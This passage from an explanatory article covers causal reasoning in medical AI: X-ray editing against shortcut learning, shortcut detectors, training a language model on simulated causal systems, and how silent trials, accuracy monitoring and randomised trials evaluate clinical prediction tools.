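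Even with these results, choosing what to do still requires a causal model. High blood pressure helps a model predict diabetes, but if it is an effect of diabetes, as Nastl and Hardt assume, lowering it will not prevent the disease. Their tests applied models to new places and groups, but nobody acted on the predictions. They say their findings do not contradict the theory, which limits only a causal model's worst error after arbitrarily large changes, and only if the data include all the direct causes. They also suggest that causal methods may be better at predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, which the asthma rule got wrong.

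A good predictor can also be part of a causal analysis. The adjustment formula in the hospital example uses the death rate in each severity group, with and without treatment. When patients differ in hundreds of ways instead of one, an analyst needs a predictive model to estimate those rates. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) found in simulations that a general-purpose model for tabular data had practical advantages over conventional methods for this task. The analyst still has to supply the right causal graph.

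### Changing one thing in an X-ray

The X-ray editor that exposed shortcuts in Ark+ and three other models can also produce training data. Cooke and colleagues first checked its images with two radiologists, who found that 93% of 800 edited X-rays looked realistic. For six of the eight conditions tested, 89% to 99% of the images showed the requested abnormality. The editor was less reliable with the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, so the researchers dropped them.

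They then trained a model on real X-rays and edited copies, each with one abnormality added. The patient's body and position stay much the same, so the model cannot use them to tell the two versions apart. The table compares this model's AUC with that of a public model trained only on real X-rays from the same American collection.

| Condition | American collection: real only | With edited copies | Spanish hospital: real only | With edited copies |
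|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The gains were much smaller at the Spanish hospital, except for hernia. Some of the gains may also have come from other differences in how the two models were trained, or from the editor, which was trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital. Ark+, which trained on far more real X-rays, scored 0.877 for pneumonia at the Spanish hospital. Adding edited copies therefore did not help as much as training on more real X-rays, although part of Ark+'s lead may come from shortcuts that work at that hospital.

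In the editing test, the new model relied much less on unrelated abnormalities. But each edited picture had exactly one added abnormality, and the model learned to treat one condition as evidence against the others. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several abnormalities to the same picture to prevent this. Their study also added signs of disease but didn't remove any. Removing a lung mass from the X-ray of a patient who also has pneumonia would show whether the model could still find the pneumonia.

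Another approach is to search a model's internal activity for information it should not need, such as the patient's sex. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on artificial data with planted shortcuts. Three raised an alarm every time, even on data without a shortcut. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms but would have missed the weakest shortcut, which only five flagged. Like a probe, these detectors can show that a network contains information about sex, but not that the network uses it.

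### Training language models on simulated systems

Training a language model to reason about causes requires many questions with known answers. Real data rarely provide them, particularly for counterfactuals. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, get around this by having a language model write small programs that simulate causal systems. Suppose such a program contains the rules

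blocker = 2 × drug

tumour = 5 − blocker + U

where U stands for everything else about the patient. A patient who took no drug has a tumour of size 6. How large would it have been after one dose? With no drug there is no blocker, so U must be 1. One dose would have produced 2 units of blocker and a tumour of size 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. A computer can answer any number of such questions by running the program.

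GPT-5 built the systems one variable at a time, up to ten, and gave the variables meaningless four-letter names. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, then attempted questions about interventions and counterfactuals, and the researchers trained it on its own correct solutions. The training started with systems of two variables and worked up to eight. An answer counted as correct only if the model got every requested variable right.

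| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, without this training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The improvement carried over to medical systems, which were not in the training data, and to systems described in ordinary language instead of code. It also carried over to problems that Astorga and colleagues had not designed, including some adapted from a school mathematics test. This matters because a model can improve on one kind of question just by learning patterns in the wording, as may have happened with CLadder.

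The training transferred only partly to the medical systems, where the model gained about half as much as on the meaningless ones. A newer, slightly larger model did better on the medical systems without the training. Nearly all the problems supplied the complete causal model, so the study shows that the training improved the ability to work out what follows from known causes, but not that it helps a model discover causes or recognise when the data cannot answer a question.

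Written instructions and basic statistical tools both improved some models' results on *Causal Discovery Bench*, and they may take fewer resources than some other remedies. Neither helps if the model starts from the wrong causal graph.

### Testing the system in use

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a prediction model on live data from its own patients but doesn't show staff the predictions, so the test poses no risk to patients. It can reveal faulty data feeds, or shortcuts that fail at that hospital. However, like external validation on old records, it measures accuracy under the care that patients already receive, so a pneumonia model with the asthma rule would probably have passed.

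Many experts call for hospitals to monitor a model's accuracy after they start using it, and to update the model if accuracy falls. But as van Amsterdam and colleagues show, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

| Who gets the treatment now | Everyone got it before | No one got it before |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best outlook | A rise means harm, a fall means benefit | A rise means benefit, a fall means harm |
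| Patients at highest risk | A rise means benefit, a fall means harm | A rise means harm, a fall means benefit |

The table assumes two groups of patients whose numbers stay the same.

Retraining the model can make the problem worse. In the example of groups A and B, a model retrained after the hospital stopped treating group B would predict a 20% chance of survival for those patients instead of 50%. It would be better calibrated, but its predictions would make withholding the treatment look even more reasonable.

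A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing patients' health instead of checking the model's accuracy. It measures the overall effect of giving clinicians the tool, including the effects of automation bias and of good advice that they ignore. But it needs many patients. If treatment fails for 2.0% of patients, a trial needs about 10,800 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. It needs more if it randomises clinicians rather than individual patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The Kenyan trial that measured patients' health analysed 9,347 patients in total, so its inconclusive result is not surprising.

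A trial's results also cover only the model and working habits it tested. A hospital that later changes either could keep withholding the tool from a small, random share of clinicians to maintain a current comparison.

### A checklist for one tool

A medical tool might read a pneumonia patient's X-ray and medical record, estimate the risk of death, advise the doctor whether to admit the patient, and answer questions about treatments. Different tests would reveal different errors about cause and effect in such a tool.

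| Possible error | Test | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The tool recognises the scanner or ward instead of the disease | Swap markers and borders between X-rays | The estimate changes although the lungs are the same |
| It mistakes another abnormality for evidence of pneumonia | Add a lung mass to a clear X-ray | The pneumonia score rises sharply |
| It treats the benefit of past care as a feature of the patient | Find out what care the "low-risk" patients received | They survived with intensive care, and few went home |
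| Its developers chose the wrong target, such as cost | Compare the health of patients with the same score | One group is consistently sicker |
| It relies on a pattern that does not hold at this hospital | Run a silent trial | Accuracy is much lower than in development |
| It ignores how doctors chose whom to treat | Give it the same death rates with two different accounts of that choice | It gives the same advice both times |
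| Its advice leads to worse care | Randomise which clinicians have the tool | More patients die or return to hospital |

The sixth test could use the table of 2,000 hospital patients. The tool should recommend the treatment if doctors gave it mainly to patients who were already severely ill, but not if doctors assigned it at random and the treatment caused the severe illness.

The third test has to come before the randomised trial, because a trial of a tool with the asthma error would send home people who need intensive care. If the records contain very few asthma patients whom doctors treated at home, the tool should not advise on asthma patients.

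The trial should still report results separately for patients with asthma. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients have asthma and that the tool raises their death rate from 2% to 6%, causing 20 more deaths. If it also lowers the death rate among the other 9,500 from 10% to 9.8%, it prevents 19 deaths, and the overall rate hardly changes.
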